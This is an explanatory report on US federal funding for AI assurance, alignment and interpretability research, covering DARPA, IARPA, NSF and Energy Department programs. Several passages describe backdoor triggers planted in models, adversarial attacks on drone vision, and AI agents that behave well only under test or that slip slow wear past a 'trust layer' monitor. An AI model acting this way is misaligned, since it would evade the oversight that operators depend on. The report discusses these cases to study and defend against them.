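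Such proofs can use Lipschitz continuity, which limits how quickly a model's output can change as its input changes. A function *f* has this property with constant *L* if |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* · |*x* − *y*| for all inputs *x* and *y*. Suppose a model gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "truck," and any score above 0.5 counts as a truck. If *L* is 2, the score cannot drop by 0.4 unless the input changes by at least 0.2. The model will therefore classify every image less than 0.2 away from the original as a truck, including untested images.

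Language models are much harder. Two sentences can differ by one word and have opposite meanings, so researchers need a measure of distance that reflects meaning. The values of *L* that they can prove for large networks are also usually too high to guarantee anything useful.

DARPA divides the work between teams that develop theories and a team that tests them. Kitware, a software company, leads the testing. According to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, the theory teams try to predict, with formal guarantees, the outputs of transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots. SRI International, a research institute in California, won a $1,768,725 contract in May 2025, according to SAM Daily's copy of the federal award notice, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025).

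The program was still running in 2026. Its manager, Shafto, planned to review progress after one year, according to *Combining theory and benchmarks*, the summary of a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. Shafto wrote in the summary that there was still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment." DARPA does not appear to have published numerical results for the program as a whole.

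A guarantee about a model's abilities would not reveal its goals. Proof that an agent can write correct code however the instructions are worded does not show whether it will also insert a backdoor. A guarantee about behavior would help more. If researchers could prove that an agent takes a forbidden action less than once in a million tasks, that limit would apply whether the cause was a wrong goal or an ordinary error. But many statistical guarantees assume that real tasks resemble test tasks, and an agent that can distinguish them and behaves well only in tests violates that assumption.

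### SABER

SABER stands for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness. Researchers have often tricked AI systems in laboratories, but DARPA notes that they usually controlled the data and could see inside the model. An enemy would rarely have those advantages, so the experiments are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work in combat.

DARPA is funding a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, and the tools it needs. The call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, covers autonomous ground and air systems. For instance, the team might paint a pattern on a truck so that a drone's camera fails to recognize the truck. It might also tamper with the computer running the model, which DARPA counts as a valid attack.

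DARPA's SABER program is adversarial robustness research with almost no connection to misalignment. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA told an applicant that language models and other foundation models were outside the scope of the program's exercises. The focus is on "discriminative AI," meaning models that classify or detect things. A model that only labels objects in a camera image can be wrong or easy to fool, but it does not make plans and has no obvious way to hide a goal from its operators.

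SABER's contracts are larger than AI Forge's. The defense company BAE Systems won one for $3,888,370 on February 1, 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a second from the same day, for $4,699,075. Together they are worth more than five AI Forge projects at the first-round maximum of $1.5 million each, although they may also last longer.

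BAE's contract pays the company's costs instead of a fixed price, because DARPA judged the research too uncertain to price in advance. The final payments could therefore differ from the amount in the notice. As with AI Quantified, DARPA does not appear to have published program-wide results.

### Three other DARPA programs

CLARA is a newer DARPA program to build AI systems that people can check. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, the agency wants to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions from explicit rules. For example, a medical planning system might use a neural network to read a scan and then choose a treatment by applying written rules, each of which a doctor could check.

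That would leave fewer places for a wrong goal to affect a decision unnoticed. It would not help if the network misreported the scan to bring about a particular treatment, since the rules would then work correctly on false information. The value for alignment depends on how much of the important reasoning happens in the part people can inspect.

DARPA's In the Moment program, announced in 2022, comes closer to the ordinary meaning of alignment. It covers decisions on which experienced people disagree, such as which wounded soldier to treat first. Researchers measure how a trusted person makes these decisions and build algorithms that decide similarly. This work could reveal that a system has the wrong priorities, but only if the system makes the same kinds of choices in the study as on the battlefield. The program isn't designed to catch a system that imitates the trusted person only during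 testing.

In 2026, DARPA also requested proposals for *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence* (DICE), a program on groups of AI agents whose collective behavior emerges without central direction. Methods for keeping such groups within limits could be useful for AI control, since agents that are harmless alone may cause damage together. But they might be useful only for making drone swarms more efficient.

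### IARPA's work on hidden triggers

IARPA began TrojAI in 2019 to detect backdoors, also called Trojans, in AI models. A backdoor stays hidden until the model's input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, a car's vision system might recognize every stop sign except those with a yellow sticker, which it classifies as speed limit signs.

Evaluators, including a team at NIST, trained large collections of models and planted triggers in about half of them. Research teams then wrote software to estimate the probability that each model contained a trigger. Because the evaluators knew which models did, they could score the software exactly.

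Some teams tried to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small change that made a model give the same wrong answer on many inputs. Others trained a second model to recognize the statistical traces that poisoning leaves in a model's weights.

TrojAI studied backdoor attacks, but it is the intelligence program most relevant to alignment because a test for backdoors might also reveal a concealed goal. TrojAI's triggers were usually specific, like a sticker or a phrase. A misaligned model might instead react to a broad trigger, such as a belief that nobody is watching, which a search for small input changes could miss. The other detection method needs many examples of models known to be bad, and nobody has a large collection of models that developed concealed goals on their own.

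IARPA introduced the BENGAL program in 2023 to study faults in language models that could mislead intelligence analysts or expose secrets. These include bias, invented facts and leaks of sensitive information. Most of this work concerns reliability, because an invented source can ruin a report even if the model has no goal of deceiving anyone. It is unclear whether the program is still active.

### What the defense budget books record

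The Department of War's (formerly Defense) *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), a summary table, divides DARPA's $5.04 billion request into nine budget lines, none of them named for AI. DARPA replaced its old research lines with new ones in fiscal year 2026, so funding under an old line drops to zero even if the research continued.

| DARPA budget line, in millions of dollars | FY2025 actual | FY2026 total | FY2027 request |
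|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Research Sciences (old) | 280.0 | – | – |
| Basic Operational Medical Research Science (old) | 86.3 | – | – |
| Emerging Opportunities (new) | – | 357.6 | 387.6 |
| DARPA Advanced Technology Development (new) | – | 1,618.1 | 1,568.1 |
| All DARPA lines | 4,409.0 | 4,788.5 | 5,039.4 |

DARPA gives its FY2026 budget as $4.322 billion, which excludes $467 million it received through a separate law, Public Law 119-21. The 2027 request is 17% higher than that budget figure, but only 5% higher than the FY2026 total with the additional money included.

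AI Quantified probably belongs under Emerging Opportunities, a budget line for basic research. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*, a commercial summary of the 2026 justification book, lists "AI assurance" among the efforts in mathematics and computer science. The budget line also includes "trusted algorithmic decision-making," which is probably the In the Moment program, and research on field anesthesia, nuclear decay and antimicrobial-resistant infections.

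HigherGov gives no amount for either effort. Defense justification books normally list amounts for individual efforts, but the efforts' generic titles make it hard to match an amount to a program. A contract the size of SRI's would be about 0.5% of the Emerging Opportunities line, so DARPA could double or cancel one without visibly changing the total.

The White House National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) breaks down research funding by subject. It puts DARPA's AI research at $322.3 million in fiscal year 2024 and an estimated $323.9 million in 2025, with $241.8 million requested for 2026. The request would be a 25% cut from 2025, but Congress may not have followed it. The AI category includes both work that makes AI more capable and work on interpretability and control, with no separate figure for either.

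The 2026 request came before the AI Action Plan, so the proposed cut cannot show how DARPA responded to the plan, even though the council describes the request as supporting it. The council lists IARPA as a participating agency, but the budget tables have no row for it. The government publishes total national intelligence spending, but not IARPA's share.

### What classification hides

Matching every budget line exactly to public programs would still leave out classified research. HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* describes one project within that $1.57 billion line as funding for classified DARPA programs, which public budget documents do not detail. Elsewhere in the defense budget, the department requested another $8.96 billion for 2027 under "Classified Programs," without naming the agencies or subjects.

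DARPA has publicly announced *Bordeaux* (2026), a classified AI program, but outsiders can learn little about the research from the announcement. The public call for proposals has many pages on security clearances, approved buildings and special laptops, and a one-sentence background section on the research: "Bordeaux will research cyber security performance in AI." That could mean protecting AI models from hackers, measuring how well AI can hack, or both.

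The research is top secret and requires special access in addition to a clearance. Each organization could have at most 12 people, excluding security staff, approved to read the classified details and write its proposal. DARPA planned three months of security preparation followed by 36 months of research, and expected to make several awards. Applicants had to submit their costs in unclassified form, so the public may eventually learn how much a company received but not what it did.

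Some classified programs may well study AI agents that deceive their operators, since military agencies have good reason to worry about such agents. This research could add to total federal spending on alignment without helping most alignment researchers, who could not read, test or build on the results.

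## National Science Foundation grants for alignment and interpretability

NSF planned to spend $965 million on AI in fiscal year 2025, but it publishes no separate figure for alignment or interpretability. Apart from AI Forge, its joint program with DARPA, its clearest commitments to these subjects are $10.9 million in grants for safe AI systems in 2023 and a $9 million grant in 2024 for a platform that lets researchers study the inner workings of large language models. The 2023 program has closed, and NSF does not appear to have replaced it. None of the large AI projects it announced in 2025 and 2026 is mainly about alignment.

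### What the AI total includes

*Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's budget request for fiscal year 2026, lists a request of $655.23 million, 3.1% more than the $635.65 million in NSF's spending plan for 2024. The proposed growth is over two years because the 2025 column is empty. NSF had not settled that year's figure when it wrote the chapter.

NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (April 2026) supplied the missing figure for 2025, a plan of $965.18 million, which is 52% more than in 2024. The president requested $655.23 million for 2027, the same amount as for 2026. That is slightly more than in 2024 but 32% less than the 2025 plan.

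| Fiscal year | AI, in millions of dollars | All of NSF, in millions of dollars | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 plan for AI, enacted total | 635.65 | 9,060.0 | 7.0% |
| 2025 plan | 965.18 | 8,826.0 | 10.9% |
| 2026 request | 655.23 | 3,903.2 | 16.8% |
| 2026 enacted | Not published | 8,750.0 | – |
| 2027 request | 655.23 | 3,963.2 | 16.5% |

Some sources give the 2025 total as $9,060 million. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* attributes the difference to $234 million for construction that Congress had labeled as emergency funding and President Trump canceled. The 2027 figure excludes $900 million for an Antarctic research ship, which the administration wants to pay for through a separate kind of funding.

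Congress gave NSF more than twice what the president requested for 2026, but it is unclear how much of that is for AI. NSF had still not published an AI figure for the year when the House Science Committee reviewed the request in July 2026. NSF's AI page, now called *Super Intelligence*, lists NSF's AI investments as "over $700 million each year," which is too high for 2024 and far below the plan for 2025.

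NSF does not explain the 52% jump in its AI funding figure between 2024 and 2025. The figure covers grants from across NSF's whole budget that it labels as AI, so NSF may have funded much more AI research or applied the label to more of its existing research. NSF warns in a footnote that the AI funding "may have overlap with other topics and programs." For example, a grant for an AI model that designs materials for quantum computers could count toward NSF's totals for AI, quantum science and advanced materials, so adding the three totals would count some of the money more than once.

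The total also covers much more than research on AI itself. Under the 2026 request, AI funding in NSF's computing directorate, the one most likely to support alignment research, would fall 17%, from $342.18 million in 2024 to $284.54 million. AI funding would more than double in biology, to $50 million, and rise from about $2 million to $24 million in the geosciences. Most of that growth would presumably pay for scientists to use AI on problems such as protein design or weather.

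One change in the text is more favorable to alignment. In its 2026 request, NSF promised to support "explainability and robustness of AI-based decision-making." A year later, it replaced "explainability" with "interpretability, control," the wording used in the AI Action Plan. The phrase appears in a list of about a dozen research subjects, and NSF did not specify an amount for it. NSF said new investments in its AI institutes would go to AI for science and to combining AI with quantum technology.

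### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 to 2024

NSF came closest to running an alignment program before the current administration took office. In February 2023, NSF and two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, asked for proposals on "learning-enabled systems," meaning any system with a machine-learning component. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), described a planned $20 million in funding over two fiscal years, with about nine awards in each. Small projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

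Some of the program's funding was private. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program under its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence." If the planned $20 million included this grant, the planned federal share was $15 million.

The call covered misalignment without using the word. NSF listed a system "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures that researchers should prevent. It also noted that safety may require reverse-engineering a model's internal logic to find unexpected behavior that ordinary tests would miss. NSF excluded research on defending AI against attackers, one of AI Forge's main subjects. The program's stated scope was therefore closer to alignment than AI Forge's is.

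The grants were less close. NSF chose 11 projects in the first round, for an average of about $1 million each. Sorted by NSF's short descriptions, most concern machines in the physical world or general methods for dealing with unfamiliar conditions:

| Main subject | Projects | Lead universities |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA |
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems | 5 | Princeton; Pennsylvania; Illinois; Virginia; Nebraska |
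| Power grids | 1 | Virginia Tech |
| General methods for safe learning | 3 | Wisconsin; Michigan; Pennsylvania |

The two projects on generative AI are closest to alignment. The Harvard team planned to develop mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT "will not stray from their intended behavior," along with checks and fail-safes. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois wanted to verify the behavior of AI that generates sequences, such as text, and to align it with human values. If both projects received average grants, they account for about $2 million of the $10.9 million.

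The other nine projects are worthwhile safety research, but they would not reveal much about a model's goals. For instance, the University of Virginia team creates rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software may fail, then improves the software, whose goal of driving safely is not in doubt.

NSF's rules may have favored this kind of project. Applicants had to define safety precisely, list their assumptions about the environment and show how they would test the result. Larger projects also needed experiments on a real system. A robotics group can meet these requirements easily, for example by defining safety as staying at least two meters from pedestrians and measuring the distance. Nobody has an equally precise definition of "doing what the user intends" for a language model. The University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory took part in two of the first grants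 (Mallon, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, December 2023).

The second and last deadline was in January 2024. NSF does not appear to have announced those awards as a group, so it is unclear whether the agency spent the full $20 million. GrantEngine, a commercial grants database, lists one award from the partnership, which is worth up to $400,000 and runs until July 2027. The funded researchers test safety methods on small self-driving cars.

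NSF has since archived the program. A team that would have applied to it can still apply to Future Computing Research, NSF's general program for computer science. According to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's list of grant opportunities, that program has a budget of $280 million and typically awards $150,000 to $250,000 a year for three or four years. Its budget is much larger than the archived program's, but alignment proposals have to compete with work on databases, chips and networks, and the reviewers may know little about alignment.

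### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric is NSF's clearest investment in interpretability. NSF awarded Northeastern University $9 million to build a shared platform where researchers can see and change the internal computations of large language models. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern, leads the project, which the university announced on May 2, 2024, in *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024).

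The platform addresses academic researchers' limited access to large models. They usually have to study open models, because companies rarely show outsiders their models' internal activity, and few laboratories have the hardware for the largest of these. Many large models have over 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes. A common data-center chip in 2024 held 80 gigabytes, so a laboratory needed at least three chips to load a model of that size and more to experiment on it. A model with 405 billion parameters required at least 11.

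Bau's team keeps the models running on a shared supercomputer at the University of Illinois and lets researchers send experiments to it. Suppose the university team that studies concealed goals has found a pattern of activity that seems to represent such a goal. To test this, the team writes a short program that prompts the model, pauses it at a chosen layer, weakens the pattern and lets the model finish its answer. The program runs on a copy of the model that many groups use at once, and the team gets back only the results it requested. If the model stops pursuing the concealed goal when the pattern is weakened, the team has evidence that the pattern helps cause the behavior.

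HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record, also describes plans for a training program and a free software library. The team develops the training program with a network of 63 universities and colleges. The library is designed to let researchers write an experiment once and run it on either a small model in their own laboratory or a large one on the platform. The team has released the library, called NNsight, and has let researchers experiment remotely on open models as large as the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama.

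NSF obligated only $1.6 million of the announced $9 million at the start. By August 2025 it had obligated $6.2 million, or 69%, according to HigherGov. The project runs until the end of April 2028, so NSF still has time to provide the other $2.8 million.

Alignment research is only one use of the platform, which NSF expects to benefit fields from medicine to linguistics. When NSF announced the grant, program director Eleni Miltsakaki said the project could help researchers learn what makes language models safe and secure, in line with President Biden's executive order on AI. The award record still listed the grant as ongoing in August 2025, after the order had been repealed.

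The platform hosts only models whose developers have released the weights, so alignment researchers cannot use it to study the internals of the leading American companies' best systems. They can still use it to develop methods that a company could then apply to its own models. NSF does not appear to have announced a successor for after April 2028.

### The large AI projects of 2025 and 2026

NSF's recent AI projects are much larger than these two and are mostly meant to make AI more useful. In 2025 it announced $100 million for five National AI Research Institutes and a coordinating hub. NSF said the institutes' subjects range from "materials discovery to human-AI collaboration" and include science and mathematics education. It said their purpose is to turn research into "scalable, practical solutions that improve lives."

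Some of the institutes' work may still be relevant to alignment. The one led by Brown University studies how to build AI assistants that people can trust in sensitive areas such as mental health. An assistant that encourages a distressed user's delusions because it learned to please people has a misaligned goal, and a method for preventing this could be useful well beyond mental health. But an institute like this also has to study privacy, medical accuracy and how patients react, so not all of its budget should count as alignment funding.

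The open-model project with Nvidia is less directly connected to alignment and interpretability. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, leads the project and is building models for fields such as biology and materials science. NSF chose the project to speed up science, but the models are to be fully open, which could also help alignment researchers. If a model's developers publish its training data as well as its weights, researchers can trace an unwanted behavior back to the examples that may have caused it. Most open models don't allow this because their developers keep the data private.

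NSF's largest new initiative is X-Labs, which will pay independent teams of researchers and engineers as they reach agreed milestones. In May 2026, NSF announced $1.5 billion for it over the next decade. The first two topics were scientific instruments and quantum technology. In September, NSF added the last three for the year: AI for physical systems, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics." None of the five topics is about the goals or inner workings of AI models, though a team working on AI for physical systems might study how to keep robots within limits.

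NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026) lists a separate set of 12 funding calls, also worth more than $1.5 billion in total. The calls cover biology, chemistry, physics and other broad fields, and there is a similar gap, since none has AI safety or interpretability in its title. Only one, Expeditions in Computing, is from the computing directorate, though mathematicians and engineers could propose relevant work under others.

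Expeditions could support alignment research on a larger scale than NSF has yet attempted. According to NSF's *New funding opportunity*, a project can receive up to $15 million over up to seven years. The maximum award would exceed the whole first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and last far longer than a one-year AI Forge project. However, NSF expects to choose only two to four projects from all of computer science. Preliminary proposals were due on December 2, 2026, and full proposals are due in July 2027, so the winners will probably not receive money until fiscal year 2028.

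### Why a keyword count goes wrong

Anyone can search the titles and abstracts of NSF grants online, but searching for "alignment," restricting the dates and adding up the amounts would not work as a measure of alignment funding. The public descriptions of the 11 safety projects and the Deep Inference Fabric show why. Of these 12, the Harvard project, the UCLA project and the Deep Inference Fabric are close to alignment or interpretability. The table shows what different search terms would find in the descriptions.

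| Search term | Projects found | Relevant | False matches | Relevant projects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "safe" or "safety" | 12 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| "alignment" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "align" in any form | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "interpretability" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "language models" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "generative AI" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A search for "safety" finds all three relevant projects, but three quarters of its matches are irrelevant. A search for "interpretability" misses even the Deep Inference Fabric, whose abstract instead uses phrases such as "internal workings." Searching for all the narrower terms together would find exactly the three relevant projects, but only because the sample is small and every project in it concerns AI.

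The twelve projects were chosen for their subject, so they cannot show the error rate for NSF as a whole. The 11 safety descriptions are also shorter than full abstracts, which may contain more of the search terms. Searching the whole database for "alignment" would return many false matches, since biologists align DNA sequences and astronomers align mirrors. In the AI chapter of NSF's 2027 budget request, the word appears only in the phrase "in alignment with these priorities."

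Even a correct list of projects could give a wrong total, because NSF often makes a separate award to each university on a shared project. In fiscal year 2025, one of its education programs funded 26 projects through 30 awards. The 11 safety projects have 18 listed university participants, counting a university once for each project it joined, so they could appear as up to 18 awards. Dollar amounts can also mislead, because a search may record either the committed or the announced sum, and the two differ for some grants, such as the Deep Inference Fabric.

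A useful count would therefore require combining several search terms, merging awards for the same project and reading each abstract. For awards since autumn 2026, the search terms would also need to include "super intelligence". Two careful readers might still disagree about half of the borderline projects, so publishing a list of the projects counted would be better than publishing only a total.

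### Terminated grants and slower awards

In April 2025, NSF began terminating grants that it said no longer fit its priorities, particularly those on diversity and misinformation. It ended well over a thousand that spring. Alignment was not a target, so researchers in the field probably lost few grants. Some may have lost funding because their projects also dealt with bias. NSF listed preventing "bias and discrimination in AI technologies" among the UCLA project's aims, for instance.

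The administration's disputes with individual universities were a greater danger to alignment research. In May 2025, NSF terminated well over 100 grants at Harvard, and that summer it suspended about 300 at UCLA. Federal judges ordered the government to restore the funding at UCLA in August and at Harvard in September. The two safety projects closest to alignment are at Harvard and UCLA. It is unclear whether either lost money, but even a pause of a few months can force a small research group to lay off a postdoctoral researcher.

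NSF also awarded 21% fewer new grants in fiscal year 2025, for a total of 8,377, according to a fact sheet by AIMBE (2026), an association of biomedical engineers. Congress gave the accounts that fund these grants the same amounts in 2025 as in 2024, including $7,176.5 million for NSF's main research account. NSF may have made fewer grants because it made larger ones, committed more of each grant's money in the first year, or left more money for 2026. Any of these would have reduced the number of researchers who started a project that year.

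If alignment grants fell by the same 21%, a field that would have received ten new grants received about eight. A difference that small would be hard to distinguish from chance, even with a perfect count. The closure of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program probably mattered more, since the program had been expected to make about nine awards a year.

Political appointees now also have more say over individual grants. An August 2025 executive order requires senior appointees to review discretionary awards, according to the House Science Committee. The extra review can delay a grant even if the appointee supports it, although an administration that wanted more interpretability research could also use its influence to favor such proposals. In April 2026, President Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies and approves its largest awards, and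 the seats were still empty in early July.

The president's budget request for 2027 would have a much larger effect than anything in 2025. NSF estimates that under the request it would make 2,100 research grants, down from 5,800 in its 2025 plan, and that the share of proposals it funds would fall from 18% to 7%. Its computing directorate would lose 63% of its budget. Congress rejected a request of almost the same size for 2026, so cuts this deep are unlikely to become law. But an alignment researcher deciding in late 2026 whether to hire a doctoral student for five years cannot rule them out.

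## Energy Department laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission has far more money than AI Forge or NSF's safety grants, but nearly all of it is for using AI in science. By October 2026 the department had chosen 297 research projects for the first year. Lists from three of its laboratories cover 89 of them, and ten of those projects' titles mention assurance, verification, uncertainty or robustness. None of the 89 titles mentions an AI system's goals. The laboratories also study AI security outside Genesis, and they have large computers and testing experience that most alignment researchers lack.

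### The order and the platform

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Administration members compared its scale to that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*). Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, directs the program.

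The Genesis Mission's main planned product is the American Science and Security Platform. *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) describes it as a system that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific datasets. A chemist looking for a better battery material, for example, might have an AI agent read past results, simulate thousands of candidates on a supercomputer and send the best ten to a robotic laboratory. The measurements would then go back into the model for another round.

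An error can spread when AI predictions affect which experiments a laboratory runs next. AI agents may also operate expensive or dangerous equipment. The Genesis Mission order requires the Energy Department to follow federal rules on cybersecurity and classified information when it runs the mission's platform, but it includes no request for research on misalignment.

### How the department chose 297 projects

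The Department of Energy asked for proposals in March 2026. Its slides for applicants, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), list 21 topics divided into 99 focus areas. Seventeen topics are problems in science and engineering, such as fusion, critical minerals and the power grid. The other four cover needs of the mission's platform, including scientific reasoning and cybersecurity. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's nuclear weapons agency, handles the security-related challenges separately, so the public project lists omit some of the work.

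The department received about 5,000 submissions, according to MeriTalk (2026). In July it selected 278 projects, equal to less than 6% of that number. The success rate was probably higher than this, because every institution in a collaborative team had to submit its own copy of the application. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

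All but one of the 278 projects are in Phase I, and each of these receives $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. The exception appears to be Prometheus, which Penn State (2026) identifies as the first Phase II award. Idaho National Laboratory leads Prometheus, which aims to use AI to build and run nuclear plants. The department plans to spend $60 million on it over three years.

In October the department added 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million and six more Phase I projects (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026)). The two announcements cover 296 projects, one fewer than the department's total, perhaps because it selected another project between them. At the standard Phase I amounts, the whole group would cost roughly $360 million to $430 million. Some of that money depends on future appropriations, and the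 department said in July that selecting a project did not commit the department to funding it.

After six months, the department will decide whether each Phase I team may continue. It will judge teams by whether AI is on course to transform their research, and only a small fraction will advance to Phase II. A team that showed an AI system to be untrustworthy could therefore lose its funding even though the result was useful.

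### New money, old money and credits

The announced sums overlap, so they cannot be added together. For instance, the Energy Department is one of the agencies behind the $5 billion pledge.

| Announcement | Amount | Source or status |
|---|---|---|
| Awards in December 2025 | Over $320 million | 2025 tax law and other department appropriations |
| First call for proposals, 2026 | $293.76 million | Appropriations from 2026 and earlier years |
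| Pledges by about 15 agencies | Over $5 billion | Agencies' budgets, with no full breakdown |
| Pledges by 11 companies | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing credits |
| Request for the department's AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers of Congress |
| Senate draft for Genesis work, 2027 | Up to about $467.8 million | Not yet law |

The first row shows the clearest new federal money. Congress provided $150 million in the 2025 tax law for AI models at the Energy Department. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) lists that money as one source of the $320 million awarded in December. Even if all $150 million went into those awards, at least $170 million came from the department's other funds. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that national laboratories received most of the total, including $30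 million for Argonne.

The $5 billion is much harder to trace. Kovac reported that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House committee the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. Agarwal, in *Many AAU Institutions Among DOE’s First Genesis Awards for AI Driven Science*, still found its source unclear, and noted that agencies were contributing datasets and facilities as well as research awards. According to AIP, the Defense Department was on track to commit over $200 million in 2026 funds and planned more than $1.3 billion after that. Its share could be about 30% of the pledge. NIST joined in August through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure, which are separate from CAISI (NIST, 2026).

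Some of these pledges may change very little. NASA could, for example, count a dataset toward Genesis that it had already planned to publish. It could also cancel a telescope study to pay for an AI project, which would move money from one kind of research to another. A headline total does not distinguish between these cases.

By the fall of 2026, there were reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis. He disputed them in Zhang's interview, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The department did pay for its awards largely from money Congress had already given it for research. Its biological and environmental research program, for example, selected 58 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *2026 Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). At the Phase I rate, they would cost $29 million to $43.5 million.

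That is compatible with Gil's denial if the program would have funded similar research anyway and scientists are now using AI to do it. The denial is harder to defend if the program rejected good proposals on soil or clouds because the applicants had no use for AI. The department does not appear to have published a comparison with earlier grants, which would settle the question.

Congress has been reluctant to add much more. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported that the ceiling in the Senate's draft covers three of the department's offices. That ceiling therefore isn't directly comparable to the $1.2 billion request for one office. "We are limited by funding," Gil said in November. The department was still operating at 2026 funding levels under the continuing resolution.

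The companies' pledges of AI tools and computing credits do not fill that gap in cash. Nvidia promised $1 billion, the chipmaker AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). A company can value credits at the price it charges customers, which may be well above what the computing costs to provide. Scientists who need computing can still use the credits, but a laboratory cannot hire researchers with them.

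### Searching the project titles

Project lists from three laboratories give some idea of how much of Genesis concerns the trustworthiness of AI. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) lists 48 projects in which it takes part, and Brookhaven Lab (2026) lists 37. *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects* (2026), in Sandia Lab News, lists the six that Sandia leads. Two projects appear on two lists each, so the three lists cover 89 different projects.

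| Word in the title, in any form | Projects | What the word refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 4 | Power grids (2), clouds, fluid flow |
| Robust | 3 | Particle accelerators, chemical manufacturing, AI in power grids |
| Verify | 2 | Physics software, AI agents that manage cooling |
| Assure | 1 | A simulated nuclear reactor |
| Interpret | 1 | Particle collisions |
| Trust, safety, alignment | 0 | – |

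The project on particle collisions is a false match, since it is about interpreting physics data. The other ten are Phase I projects, so together they cost $5 million to $7.5 million. At least three of the ten may have little to do with the reliability of AI. Two have titles that seem to refer to uncertainty in power grids rather than in AI, and a third aims to keep a particle accelerator running.

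If the same share of all 297 projects matched, there would be about 33, worth some $17 million to $25 million at Phase I rates. This estimate is rough because these laboratories' projects are not a random sample and titles are a poor guide to content. The call for proposals allows another rough estimate, since five of its 99 focus areas deal with trustworthy or secure AI. If the department spread its awards evenly across the areas, 15 projects would belong to those five and would cost $7.5 million to $11.3 million.

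The five areas suggest that the Department of Energy uses "trustworthy" to mean correct and secure against attack. Two areas in its full call for proposals cover AI coding tools that guarantee numerical correctness and models that can derive and check mathematical statements. The other three cover tools that probe scientific AI models for weaknesses, check whether anyone has tampered with training data, or detect an attack on a model while it runs. The department noted that the "black box" nature of many models makes tampering hard to detect. Interpretability could help with that, but the department did not make it a focus area.

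This call would be an awkward fit for the university team that studies concealed goals. The team would have to present its work as protection against attackers, perhaps by planting a concealed goal as a backdoor and testing whether its tools could find it. It would also need a partner from a national laboratory or a company, and its university could submit only one application in that focus area.

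### A trust layer for particle accelerators

The University of Texas at Arlington leads one of the projects closest to AI control. Many of the department's accelerators and light sources, which produce intense X-rays for studying materials, run on open-source control software called EPICS. Operators increasingly rely on AI models to interpret data and guide decisions in real time. The team plans to build a "trust layer" between the model and the equipment (Lopez, 2026, *UTA selected for landmark DOE AI initiative*).

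If a model recommended a sharp change in the current of a magnet that steers the beam, the trust layer would check how the model has been behaving, assign the recommendation a risk score and explain the score to the operator. If the score were too high, the software would block the recommendation. The software has to work quickly because a beam can damage equipment before an operator has time to read a warning.

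The department is providing $750,000, the most a Phase I project can get, according to Dallas Innovates' *UTA Lands DOE Genesis Mission Award to Keep AI Honest*. Los Alamos National Laboratory and three other universities are taking part. The team is mainly worried about failures, misconfiguration and cyberattacks, and it had not reported results by December 2026.

The trust layer could also limit a misaligned model, since it can block dangerous commands whatever their cause. It would be less effective against a model whose commands all look normal. For instance, a model rewarded for a bright beam might choose settings that are individually safe but slowly wear out a component.

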